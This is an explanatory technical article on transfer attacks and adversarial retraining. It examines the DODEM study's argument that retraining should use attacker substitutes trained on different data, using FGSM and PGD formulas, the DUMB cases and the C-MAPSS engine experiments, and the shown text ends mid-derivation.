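# Adversarial retraining when the attacker's substitute model is trained on different data from the target

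## Transfer attacks, adversarial retraining and the assumption of shared data

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that changes almost too small for a person to notice could make image classifiers fail, and that the same altered images often made other networks fail too, including some trained on different images. An attacker who cannot inspect a deployed model can therefore use a transfer attack, building adversarial examples on their own model and then sending them to the deployed one. A common defence is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on altered inputs with their correct labels.

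Many transfer experiments train the substitute and target models on the same data. Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli (2023) argued in *DODEM* that adversarial retraining "should be modified" because a real attacker may not have the target's data. Whether that follows depends on which procedure "adversarial retraining" refers to and how the two models' datasets differ, and the literature is imprecise about both.

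### One altered image

In this example, a logistic regression tells handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Each image has 784 pixels with values between 0 (no ink) and 1 (ink). The model multiplies each pixel $x_i$ by a learned weight $w_i$, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and picks the digit by the sign of the total, $w^\top x + b$. The true label $y$ is $+1$ for one digit and $-1$ for the other, so the model is right when the margin, $y(w^\top x + b)$, is positive.

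The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make under a stated measure of distance. Much of the literature uses the maximum norm, $\ell_\infty$, under which every pixel may change at once, but none by more than $\epsilon$. Under the Euclidean norm, $\ell_2$, the budget limits the overall length of the change, so a large change to one pixel leaves less for the others.

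The most damaging change to the digit model within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction hurts the right answer. This lowers the margin by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If the average weight has size $m$, a budget of 0.25 lowers the margin by $0.25 \times 784 \times m = 196m$, whereas changing one average pixel would lower it by only $0.25m$. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports that this attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A person can still read the digits at that budget, since MNIST images are nearly black and white. Photographs need a far smaller change. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest brightness step of an ordinary 8-bit image, an attack in the same paper changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image network, from panda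 to gibbon.

### The gradient attacks

A deep network has no single list of weights from which to read off the harmful direction. It does have a gradient, which the attacker can compute with the same machinery that trains the network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues uses it once:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

$x$ is the original input, $x'$ the adversarial example, $y$ the correct label and $\theta$ the model's parameters. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter, and the sign function keeps only the direction. In practice the attacker also clips $x'$ to valid pixel values. The formula reproduces the attack on the 3s and 7s exactly for logistic regression, but it is an approximation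 for a deep network because it treats the loss as linear across the whole budget.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The superscript $t$ counts the steps, $\alpha$ is the step size and $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves any point outside $x+S$ to the nearest point inside it; under $\ell_\infty$ this means clipping each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from a random point in $x+S$ and, on MNIST, took 40 steps of size 0.01 with $\epsilon = 0.3$. The extra steps make the attack stronger. One of their hardened networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes,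 kept 56.1% accuracy under one-step FGSM but 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

Later experiments also use two attacks related to PGD. The basic iterative method (BIM) is PGD without the random start. The momentum iterative method (MIM) steps along a decaying sum of past gradients instead of the latest gradient alone. All of these attacks can be untargeted, to cause any wrong answer, or targeted, to lower the loss for a wrong label the attacker chooses.

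### Substitute, target and transfer

All of these formulas contain $\theta$, the parameters of the model under attack. An attacker with white-box access knows $\theta$ and can apply the formulas directly, while an attacker with black-box access does not know $\theta$. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, further divides black-box attackers by whether they can send the model trial inputs before the real attack, and by whether the model returns only a label, the scores of the top few classes, or the scores of all classes.

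In a pure transfer attack, the attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, runs FGSM or PGD on it with white-box access, and sends the resulting adversarial examples to the target, the deployed model whose weights the attacker cannot see. The attacker does not need to send the target any trial inputs first. Other papers call the substitute a "surrogate" or "source" model and the target a "victim" or "oracle".

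The two digits show what has to go right. Suppose the attacker has fitted a logistic regression of their own, with weights $w_s$, while the target has weights $w_t$. The attacker moves each pixel according to the sign of $w_s$. On pixels where the two weights have the same sign, the change hurts the target as intended; where they differ, it helps. If $p$ is the share of the target's total absolute weight that lies on pixels where the signs agree, the target's margin falls by

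$$\epsilon \, \lVert w_t \rVert_1 \, (2p - 1)$$

where $\lVert w_t \rVert_1$ is the sum of the target's absolute weights. With $p = 1$ the transfer attack is as strong as a white-box one. With $p = 0.75$ it does half the damage, and with $p = 0.5$ none. Gradient alignment is the general name for this agreement: how closely the direction that raises the substitute's loss matches the direction that raises the target's. In a deep network it varies from input to input. The substitute's training data shape $w_s$, and so bear on the attack only through $p$.

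Three measurements describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, and adversarial accuracy is its accuracy on inputs altered by a stated attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs that the target gets wrong, but studies differ in which inputs and errors they count. In the evaluations that Suya and colleagues surveyed, the attacked images are ones the target would otherwise classify correctly, and the result is scored against the true label. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) defines an adversarial example by a change in the target's answer, whether or not the original answer was correct. A study that counts errors over all inputs includes mistakes the target would have made without an attack, so a target with 90% clean accuracy starts with an ASR of 10%.

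### How common is shared data?

The shared-data assumption is that the substitute and target were trained on the same dataset. Mądry and colleagues included it in their description of the transfer attacker, who knows the target's rough architecture "and the training data set". In one of their CIFAR-10 tests, the substitute was an independently trained copy of the target. The target's accuracy was 50.0% against seven-step PGD examples computed on the target itself, and 64.2% against those computed on the copy. So even when the two models share an architecture and training recipe, some adversarial examples don't transfer.

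Suya and colleagues classified the attacks in their survey by whether the attacker's data overlap with the target's not at all, partly or completely. Researchers had explored complete overlap the most. The survey found no published attack for an attacker with plenty of data but little or no overlap, a situation they consider likely in practice. "Complete overlap" includes both the same dataset and a fresh sample from the same distribution, so we can't tell from the survey's categories how many experiments reused identical images. Research on transfer attacks did not start out by always assuming shared data, since Szegedy and colleagues had already tested networks with no training images in common.

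### Two procedures under one name

"Adversarial training" and "adversarial retraining" each refer to at least two procedures. *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021), for instance, groups training on perturbations from other models with training on PGD examples under a single heading. This is harmless for most purposes, but it obscures the distinction that matters most when considering the attacker's data.

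In fixed-substitute retraining, the developer makes the adversarial examples in advance on another model:

1. Train a substitute model on a dataset $D_s$. (The substitute's training data enter here.)
2. Train the target model on its own dataset $D_t$.
3. Take inputs $x$ with labels $y$ from $D_t$ and compute adversarial examples $x'$ from the substitute's gradient, with FGSM or another attack.
4. Add each $x'$, with its correct label $y$, to the training data.
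5. Continue to train the target on the enlarged set. The substitute and the examples $x'$ stay as they are.

Gungor and colleagues follow this pattern. They generate FGSM examples with a pretrained convolutional network, then use them to train the target models for 30 more epochs (passes through the data). The developer has to guess which substitute model a real attacker would use, because the developer generates the attacks used in retraining.

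Min-max adversarial training has no such guess in it:

1. Start with the target model and its current parameters $\theta$.
2. Draw a batch of inputs and labels from $D_t$.
3. For each input, search within the budget for the perturbation that most raises the target's own current loss, usually with PGD.
4. Adjust $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed batch.
5. Discard the perturbations and return to step 2, until training ends.

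There is no substitute in this procedure, and $D_s$ appears nowhere. Mądry and colleagues state its aim as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner part asks for the worst perturbation $\delta$ in the allowed set $S$. The outer part asks for the parameters that keep even that worst loss low, on average ($\mathbb{E}$) over inputs and labels from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Write $\delta_s$ for a perturbation that an attacker has computed on some substitute. As long as it stays within the budget, $\delta_s$ is one member of $S$, and therefore

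$$L(\theta, x + \delta_s, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

whatever data the substitute learned from. Fixed-substitute retraining lowers the left-hand side for the particular $\delta_s$ that the developer made in advance, and offers no such bound for a $\delta_s$ from a different substitute.

The inequality is exact, but training is approximate. PGD finds a high loss within the budget without proving that it is the highest. The loss is averaged over $\mathcal{D}$, so it can still be high on individual inputs, and low loss on the training set need not mean low loss on new inputs. The quality of the inner search also matters a great deal. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against FGSM at large budgets fitted the narrow set of examples FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD. The CIFAR-10 figures above show that much loss can remain after training.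 If a min-max-trained model fails on half of its white-box attacks, the bound still holds but offers little assurance.

Some procedures fall between the two. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean loss and FGSM loss, recomputing the FGSM examples against the current model throughout. This is min-max training with a weak inner step. On MNIST it cut a small neural network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Florian Tramèr and colleagues, in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), rotate the source of the examples from batch to batch between the model in training and a set of fixed pretrained models. The developer can compute the pretrained models' gradients once and reuse them, which takes less compute than generating fresh examples for every batch. The pretrained models also make the training depend on $D_s$ again.

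### Four kinds of data mismatch

Data mismatch means any difference between the substitute's training data and the target's. The term covers situations that have little in common, so applying evidence about one to another requires justification.

The mildest difference in training data is between separate samples from one distribution. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into halves and trained networks on each. The halves share no images, but the same process produced both. In the running example, the attacker has other 3s and 7s from the same collection.

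An attacker who gathers data independently will more often have a separate dataset for the same task. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) built pairs of such datasets for three tasks (bicycles against motorbikes, cats against dogs, men against women), taking one set of images from Bing and the other from Google. They removed duplicates within each set, checked the images by hand and drew 10,000 for each set, half from each class. Because the same people applied the same checks to both sets, the mismatch is probably smaller than it would be between an attacker and a company with no contact, as the researchers acknowledge. In the digits example, the equivalent attacker would scan 3s and 7s from their own family's handwriting.

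The substitute's training data can differ even more from the target's if it comes from another domain or has different labels. The substitute may have learned from paintings, cartoons or medical images while the target classifies everyday photographs. If the labels differ too, the attacker must either match the substitute's classes to the target's or choose a loss that doesn't need labels. A substitute for the digit model might have been trained only on letters. It would still respond to strokes and edges, and Suya and colleagues note that such general image features can be enough to make a substitute useful.

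Then there are synthetic data, or data that the attacker has labelled by querying the target. Papernot and colleagues begin with a very small set of inputs, such as ten images of each digit, which need not come from the target's training distribution. They send these to the target, record its labels and train a substitute on the result. To enlarge the set they compute, for every input $x$,

$$x + \lambda \, \mathrm{sign}\big(J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]\big)$$

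where $F$ is the substitute, $\tilde{O}(x)$ is the label the target gave, $J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]$ is the gradient of the substitute's output for that label, and $\lambda$ is a step size. The new points go back to the target for labels, and the cycle repeats. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. Random noise did not work as a replacement for these chosen points. Calling this a data mismatch is correct but a little misleading: the inputs differ from the target's training data, while the labels carry information straight from the target. It also requires query access, which an attacker in a pure transfer attack does not have.

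Input shift means that the attacked inputs come from a different distribution from the target's training data, whatever data the substitute was trained on. For example, if the digit model was trained on scanned digits and the attacker alters photographs of digits on a wall, there is input shift even if the substitute was trained on the same scans. If the substitute was trained only on letters and the attacker alters ordinary MNIST 3s and 7s, there is data mismatch without input shift.

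Data mismatch changes which perturbation $\delta_s$ the attacker finds, but min-max training already takes the maximum over all such perturbations. Input shift moves $x$ outside the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over which that training averages. If both change at once in a study, researchers cannot attribute a failure to the substitute's data.

### The DUMB cases

Alecci and colleagues' DUMB scheme (Dataset soUrces, Model architecture, Balance) groups transfer experiments by whether the attacker and target share a dataset source, a model architecture and a class balance, meaning the proportion of each class in the training data. The eight combinations are numbered, and later experiments reuse the numbers.

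| Case | Dataset source | Model architecture | Class balance | How it could arise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | same | same | same | The attacker has learned how the target was built, or both sides use the standard choices |
| C2 | same | same | different | The target's owner rebalances the classes of a standard dataset |
| C3 | same | different | same | Several architectures perform about equally well, or computing limits decide the choice |
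| C4 | same | different | different | The owner rebalances a standard dataset and uses another architecture |
| C5 | different | same | same | Each side collects its own data for a task with naturally even classes |
| C6 | different | same | different | Each side collects its own data, in different proportions, and uses a standard architecture |
| C7 | different | different | same | Each side collects its own data and chooses its own architecture; the proportions happen to match |
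| C8 | different | different | different | The attacker matches nothing |

In this testbed, a different source always means a separate collection for the same task, so C5 to C8 provide no evidence about different label sets or synthetic data. C2 and C4 also contain a narrower data mismatch, because class balance is a property of the training data.

Alecci and colleagues found that mismatches on all three properties weaken attacks. They treat C1 as the white-box case, in which the attacker has access to the target's own gradients. Between C1 and C5, the attacker therefore loses access to both the target's data and its weights. Comparing C3 with C7 tests the effect of the dataset source more cleanly, because the attacker uses a separate substitute in both cases and only the source changes. The same is true of comparing C2 with C6 and C4 with C8.

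## The study that called for a redesign

Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli study the industrial internet of things, the networks of sensors that monitor factory equipment, engines and other machines. Operators feed the readings to machine-learning models that estimate when a part will fail, and use the estimates to plan maintenance. An attacker with access to the network could slightly alter the readings to make a worn engine look healthy. In January 2023 they released DODEM, a "double defense mechanism" against such attacks. A detector checks for altered readings, and when it finds any, an adversarially retrained model takes over. The call to modify retraining concerns this second model.

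### The premise

Gungor and colleagues start from a claim they credit to Katy Warr's book *Strengthening Deep Neural Networks* (2019), that two models with different architectures are likely to be vulnerable to similar adversarial examples if they learned from the same data. In the chapter *Attack Patterns for Real-World Systems*, Warr explains that an attacker's choice of method depends on their knowledge of the target and their access to it. Since a real attacker may lack the target's data, Gungor and colleagues infer that developers should use substitutes trained on other data to generate retraining examples.

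Researchers do often take shared data for granted. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* makes the same complaint about the standard test, in which researchers pass examples between architectures trained on one benchmark dataset. But Warr's statement gives a condition under which transfer is likely, and it doesn't follow that transfer fails without that condition. An earlier paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016), quoted in University of Toronto lecture slides, had already made the broader claim that adversarial examples often transfer between models with different training sets, provided both models perform the same task.

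If attacks did transfer less well without shared data, a developer who had retrained against shared-data attacks would have prepared for a stronger attacker than the real one. Weaker transfer therefore would not show that existing retraining is inadequate. A redesign is justified only if attacks from mismatched substitutes do at least as much damage as those from same-data substitutes, or exploit weaknesses that retraining on same-data examples leaves open. These are empirical questions, so the argument depends on DODEM's experiments.

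### Predicting when an engine will fail

The experiments use C-MAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated aircraft engine runs. Each training record follows one engine until it fails, while each test record stops some time before failure. The model has to predict the test engine's remaining useful life, the number of operating cycles it has left. Each record gives three operational settings and 21 sensor measurements, including temperatures and pressures, for every cycle. The models take 80 cycles at a time as input.

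C-MAPSS has four datasets, which differ in how many operating conditions and types of fault the simulation includes:

| Dataset | Training engines | Test engines | Operating conditions | Fault conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| FD002 | 260 | 259 | 6 | 1 |
| FD003 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| FD004 | 249 | 248 | 6 | 2 |

Because the output is a number, there is no wrong class for the attacker to cause and no attack success rate. Gungor and colleagues measure damage by the root mean square error:

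$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{r}_i - r_i)^2}$$

Here $r_i$ is the true remaining life in case $i$, $\hat{r}_i$ is the model's prediction and $N$ is the number of cases. A higher RMSE means a more successful attack. Because the errors are squared, a few engines with very large errors can dominate the result.

The substitute is a convolutional neural network (CNN) with five layers that slide small filters along the time axis, followed by a layer of 100 units. Five of the seven target architectures are recurrent networks, which process a record cycle by cycle and carry information forward: a plain recurrent network, an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a GRU (gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM), and versions of the LSTM and GRU that read the record in both directions. The other two are hybrids. One joins a GRU to an LSTM, and the other joins a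 GRU to the substitute's CNN architecture, so it differs only partly from the attacker's model.

Mode and Hoque (2020) had already attacked such models in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics*. They built FGSM and BIM examples for CNN, LSTM and GRU models on C-MAPSS and tested the examples made for one model on the others. At the same perturbation budget, BIM raised the error about twice as much as FGSM, and its examples were also more effective after transfer. DODEM's new step was to vary the substitute's training data.

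### Sixteen transfers

Gungor and colleagues trained one substitute CNN on each of the four datasets and used each CNN to alter the test records of all four, which gives 16 combinations. In 12 of them, the substitute and the targets were trained on different datasets. The score for each combination is the average RMSE over the seven targets.

Gungor and colleagues expected the substitute trained on the same data as the targets to do the most damage on every dataset. On FD002, however, the CNN trained on FD001 raised the targets' RMSE to 79.9 cycles, against 46.7 for the CNN trained on FD002. An error of 79.9 cycles is large for engines that last between 128 and 378 cycles in the training set. The CNN trained on FD003 did the second-most damage on FD002. On FD004, the CNNs trained on FD001 and FD003 also did more damage than the one trained on FD004. They conclude that substitutes trained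 on different datasets can harm the targets more than those trained on the same one.

The comparison on FD002 is fair in that only the substitute changes, while the targets and the original test records stay the same. There is also no input shift, because the attacked records come from the dataset on which the targets trained. But the result conflicts with most of the experiments in the later section on lost transfer, and with what Alecci and colleagues found with photographs, where a mismatch in dataset source weakened attacks. It therefore needs an explanation, or at least a few more controls. Each dataset has only one CNN, so a difference between datasets could partly be a difference between training runs. Another useful control would be to test random changes of the same size. If they raised the RMSE nearly as far as the FD001-trained CNN did, the result would reflect the targets' sensitivity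 to noise more than transfer.

One possible explanation, which Gungor and colleagues did not test, is the number of operating conditions. FD001 and FD003 have one operating condition, while FD002 and FD004 have six, and the surprising results in their paper all involve a one-condition substitute attacking six-condition targets. An engine's sensor readings change with its operating condition as well as with wear. A CNN trained on only one condition hasn't been trained to distinguish these effects, so it may treat almost any change in temperature or pressure as wear. Its perturbations might then push many sensors in a consistent pattern, to which a six-condition target could be unusually sensitive. Engineers already treat changes in operating conditions as a problem for ordinary life prediction, and *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2025) reviews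 methods for adapting models from one setting to another.

The mathematics of attacking a numerical prediction suggests a second way in which operating conditions could matter. With squared error as the loss, the gradient that FGSM uses is

$$\nabla_x \big(f(x) - r\big)^2 = 2\,\big(f(x) - r\big)\,\nabla_x f(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the substitute's prediction and $r$ is the true remaining life. The sign of the first factor depends on whether the substitute's prediction is too high or too low, so FGSM pushes the prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong. A CNN attacking its own kind of data will make some errors in each direction. A CNN trained on one operating condition and faced with six may be wrong in the same direction for most engines, and its attack would push nearly all of them that way. If the targets are easier to push in that direction, the average error could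 rise a great deal even if the substitute's gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$ matches theirs poorly.

The results for the 16 combinations allow a partial test. If operating conditions are responsible, attacks built with CNNs trained on FD002 and FD004 should do similar damage against either dataset, since both have six conditions. The same should hold for FD001 and FD003. Gungor and colleagues do not analyse the results by operating condition. If the hypothesis is right, the finding applies to substitutes trained on a simpler version of the target's task, and we shouldn't expect it to hold for an attacker who collects comparable data independently.

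### The modified retraining

Gungor and colleagues took the transfer result as a reason to build retraining examples on mismatched substitutes. Their procedure is a form of fixed-substitute retraining:

1. For a given target dataset, rank the four CNNs by the average RMSE that their examples cause in the seven targets.
2. Take the CNN at the top of the ranking, provided that it was not trained on the target's own dataset.
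3. Use this CNN and FGSM to alter training records from the target's dataset. The number of altered examples equals 1% of the training data, a figure chosen after looking at validation data.
4. Retrain each target on these examples, with their correct remaining lives, for 30 more epochs.
5. Move to the next CNN in the ranking and repeat. Stop when robustness no longer improves, or when the next CNN is the one trained on the target's dataset.

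For FD002, the procedure starts with the CNN trained on FD001 and then adds the one trained on FD003. The last rule stops the procedure at the same-data CNN instead of skipping it, so mismatched CNNs ranked below it are never used. The ranking in step 1 also uses test records, so the choice of substitute is not fully independent of the data used to evaluate the defence.

When every test record was adversarial, retraining lowered the targets' RMSE by up to 67%, and by 40% on average, compared with standard training. A second substitute added little. It improved robustness by 7% on FD001 and 1% on FD002, but reduced it by 5% on FD003 and 11% on FD004, so that a single substitute was 2% better on average. If different training data expose different weaknesses, we might expect a second mismatched CNN to help more consistently than this. The result does not rule out that explanation, since the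 second CNN may have resembled the first, but it gives no support for adding more of them. (Other researchers have had different reasons for training against several substitutes, which the section on proposed changes takes up.)

Retraining also made predictions on unaltered records significantly worse. The decline was smaller with two substitutes than with one, but both versions did worse than standard training. A decline this clear is surprising if only about one training example in a hundred was adversarial. However, the description of the procedure is ambiguous. The targets may have continued training on the full dataset with the altered examples added, or on the altered examples alone. Training on the altered examples alone would make the decline much less surprising, because 30 epochs on a small and unusual set can easily undo what a model had learned. Some of the damage would then come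 from how Gungor and colleagues mixed the data, regardless of which substitute made the examples.

### A detector to limit the damage

The first part of DODEM offsets this loss. It keeps two versions of every target, one with standard training and one with adversarial retraining, and chooses between them for each sample. A detector calculates 37 features from the sensor readings: eight simple statistics such as the mean and range, four measures of how irregular the signal is, and 25 features from an autoencoder, a network trained here to reconstruct clean signals from noisy ones. The detector learns what normal samples look like and flags samples that don't match. Flagged samples go to the retrained model and the rest go to the standard one.

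Gungor and colleagues compared two detection methods. The better one, local outlier factor, flags a sample if it lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours do. They scored it with $F_2$, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, weighting the first more heavily. Its average $F_2$ was 89%, with perfect detection on FD001 but only 80% on FD004. On FD003 it scored 78% when 1% of the samples were adversarial and 98% when 20% were. These are the best scores from several settings of the detector, so an operator who had to choose the setting before an attack should expect somewhat lower scores.

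In the final tests, between 1% and 20% of the samples were adversarial. Averaged over these proportions, the complete system's RMSE was 15.4% to 36.5% lower than with retraining alone, depending on the dataset and attack. The largest single improvement was 52% over retraining alone and 64.6% over standard training.

The 52% improvement over retraining mainly measures how much retraining had reduced accuracy on clean data and how well the detector recovered it. When the detector flags a sample, the complete system uses the same retrained model as the comparison, so the two predictions are identical. They can differ only on samples that the detector sends to the standard model, and at least 80% of the test samples were clean. The improvement should therefore not be read as evidence about adversarial robustness, and it does not show whether mismatched substitutes make better retraining examples.

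An attacker who knows about the detector could also try to evade it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), which DODEM cites, had shown how to bypass ten detection methods. The attacks in DODEM's tests are designed only to raise the prediction error, and their loss has no term for avoiding detection.

### The missing comparison

To support a redesign, the experiments would have to compare the new retraining with the old. Gungor and colleagues report results for each target under standard training, retraining with one mismatched substitute and retraining with two. They did not retrain any target on examples from a same-data CNN, although this would have required little extra work, since they had already trained a CNN on every dataset. The average gain of 40% is therefore a gain over standard training, and we can't tell whether the mismatch increased it,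 reduced it or made no difference. They also did not compare their method with min-max adversarial training.

The transfer results don't fill this gap, even though the FD001-trained CNN did more damage to FD002 targets than the FD002-trained CNN did. The most damaging examples are not always the best ones to train on, because they may teach the target to resist one distinctive pattern that other attacks don't use. Whether they work better than same-data examples depends on the attacks used after retraining, where the tests have a second problem.

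Gungor and colleagues made their test attacks with FGSM, BIM and MIM, using a perturbation budget of 0.1 and, for the two iterative methods, 100 steps of 0.001. They computed the attacks on the pretrained targets and then gave the same altered records to the retrained ones. They call this a white-box test, which is accurate for the original targets. But retraining changes the weights, so for a retrained target the old examples amount to a transfer attack from an earlier version of itself, with the same architecture and training dataset. The test therefore relies on the shared-data assumption that the retraining was meant to remove.

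An attacker with white-box access to the retrained model would compute new gradients. This can make the attack much stronger than one transferred from another model, as Mądry and colleagues found when they attacked a CIFAR-10 network through an independently trained copy and then directly. DODEM's reported gains show that the retrained models resist some attacks they did not train on, since the test examples came from other architectures and included BIM and MIM. The results do not cover attacks that adapt to the retrained model, or the attacker who motivated the redesign, who has no access to the target's data and builds the attack on a mismatched substitute.

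An attacker's lack of access to the target's data can be a reason to add mismatched substitutes to the defence, but it does not justify excluding the same-data substitute, as DODEM's procedure does. The developer has the target's data and could retrain on examples from both kinds of substitute, which would also cover an insider or an attacker who had stolen the dataset. Excluding the same-data substitute could make sense if its examples took up training time that others would use better, or reduced clean accuracy more. Testing that would again require the missing version.

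### Later work by the same researchers

Gungor's web page of journal, conference and workshop papers, which has entries up to 2025, does not list DODEM. The abstract of his dissertation, *Towards Intelligent, Secure, and Efficient Industrial Internet of Things* (2023), does not include the modified retraining among the main contributions. The defence it presents is adversarial training with a deliberately varied group of models.

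A year after DODEM, Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli returned to transfer attacks in *ROLDEF* (2024), which defends models that look for intrusions in industrial network traffic. The attacker's substitute is a neural network with two hidden layers, and the targets are six kinds of model, including a neural network with three hidden layers. This time the substitute and all the targets are trained on the same data. The paper describes its black-box attacker as more realistic because an outsider has limited knowledge of the system, but it still gives that outsider the training data, and it does not cite DODEM. The attacks damaged the neural-network target most, and Gungor and colleagues attribute this to its similarity to the substitute.

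ROLDEF keeps the other part of DODEM's approach, treating a sample differently if it looks like an attack. It uses autoencoders to estimate how much an input has been altered and then to remove the alteration. As before, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean data. With no attack under way, the adversarially trained neural network had 68.1% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for ROLDEF. When all the data were adversarial, adversarial training did better, with 73.3% against 65.1%. The paper cites Mądry and colleagues for adversarial training but describes retraining models on attack data, and some of its targets, such as decision trees, have no gradient for PGD to use. This is the same confusion of names described in the previous section, so the comparison is not a clear test of min-max training.

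Chen, Gungor and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, extend the idea of choosing a defence for each sample. They train a second model, the selector, to pick from ten defences, including PGD-based adversarial training. They report that this improves F1 score, a measure of detection performance, by an average of 201% over existing defences. To test the system on unfamiliar attacks, they exclude certain perturbation budgets or whole attack methods from the selector's training and use those for the evaluation.

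## What theory says about the substitute's training data

DODEM did not compare substitutes trained on different data from the target with substitutes trained on the same data, so its results don't show whether a redesign is needed. For min-max training, the bound given earlier provides a simple theoretical argument against a redesign. If the digit model correctly classifies an image of a 3 and every version of it within the budget, no attacker who stays within the budget can fool it on that image, whatever data their substitute was trained on.

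Real models have this property for only some inputs. Let $r$ be the share of inputs for which at least one perturbation in $S$ fools the target. No substitute can push the target's error rate above $r$. For the hardened CIFAR-10 network that kept 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, $r$ is at least 54.2%, and it may be higher because PGD can miss some vulnerable inputs. A transfer attack could fool the target on most of the vulnerable inputs or very few, depending partly on the substitute's data, so the argument is decisive only when $r$ is small.

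It also has four premises: the attack stays within the budget, training makes the model robust on inputs outside the training set, the attacked inputs resemble the developer's data, and the loss of clean accuracy is acceptable.

### Testing the premises

Attackers don't have to stay within the perturbation budget. In an appendix to *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr and colleagues rotated MNIST digits by 20 degrees and then ran an iterative gradient attack. The min-max-trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified only 65% of the resulting images correctly, although its error on digits that were only rotated was below 5%. When the researchers also flipped five random pixels in each image, accuracy fell below 50%.

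In computer security, it can be hard to define a small change. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, give the example of a malware detector that looks at the sequence of system functions a program calls. If an attacker replaces a call that writes a file, it isn't clear whether a call that reads a file is a smaller change than one that writes to the system registry. Researchers can count the altered features instead, but a limit chosen this way may have little to do with what an attacker can change while keeping the malware working. This problem doesn't depend on the substitute's data, except perhaps indirectly, because an attacker with a poor substitute has more reason to try a larger change.

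Data mismatch mainly affects the premise about unseen inputs. The substitute's data can't create weak points in a min-max-trained target, because the target's training never uses those data, but they can determine whether an attacker finds the weak points that remain. The number that remain varies widely by task, and MNIST gives an overly optimistic estimate. Only 6% of the pixels in an average MNIST image have values between 0.2 and 0.8, so rounding every pixel to black or white removes most perturbations of up to 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues added this rounding step before an ordinary network and measured an error rate of at most 11.4% under a white-box iterative attack, similar to that of the min-max-trained network. They know of no such shortcut for photographs.

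Input shift is a difference between the attacked inputs and the developer's data. The formal definitions in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* exclude it, since their attacker draws inputs from the target's own distribution. On the rotated digits, where the inputs did shift, the network kept its ordinary accuracy but lost much of its robustness. (The rotation can also be described as a change that breaks the pixel budget, but the failure is the same.) An attacker who lacks the target's data will often use unfamiliar inputs too, such as their own photographs. If that attack succeeds, it may look like a failure to prepare for mismatched substitutes when the developer really needed more varied training inputs.

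The loss in clean accuracy also depends on the task. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, analyse a simple problem in which a model separates two bell-shaped clouds of points. Robust training makes the model rely less on directions that are informative but easy for an attacker to disturb, which can lower its accuracy. They also describe similar problems in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but only robust training finds it.

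The best theoretical reason to take the attacker's data into account may be that realistic attackers have poor data, which makes their attacks weak. If so, a developer who defends against the worst case gives up clean accuracy for protection that they rarely need. But this argument supports a smaller budget or a less demanding defence, and it is close to the opposite of DODEM's reasoning that mismatched substitutes can be more dangerous.

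### Gradient size and gradient alignment

When a target does have weak points, we need to know what makes a substitute good at finding them. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive an approximate answer. Write $g_t$ for the gradient of the target's loss at the input $x$, and $g_s$ for the gradient of the substitute's loss at the same input. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the target's loss is roughly a straight-line function of the change:

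$$L(\theta_t, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta_t, x, y) + \delta^\top g_t$$

The attacker can't see $g_t$, so they choose the $\delta$ that maximises $\delta^\top g_s$ instead. Under the maximum norm, the best choice is the FGSM step, $\delta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g_s)$. Putting it into the target's loss gives

$$\Delta L \approx \epsilon \, g_t^\top \mathrm{sign}(g_s) \;\le\; \epsilon \, \lVert g_t \rVert_1$$

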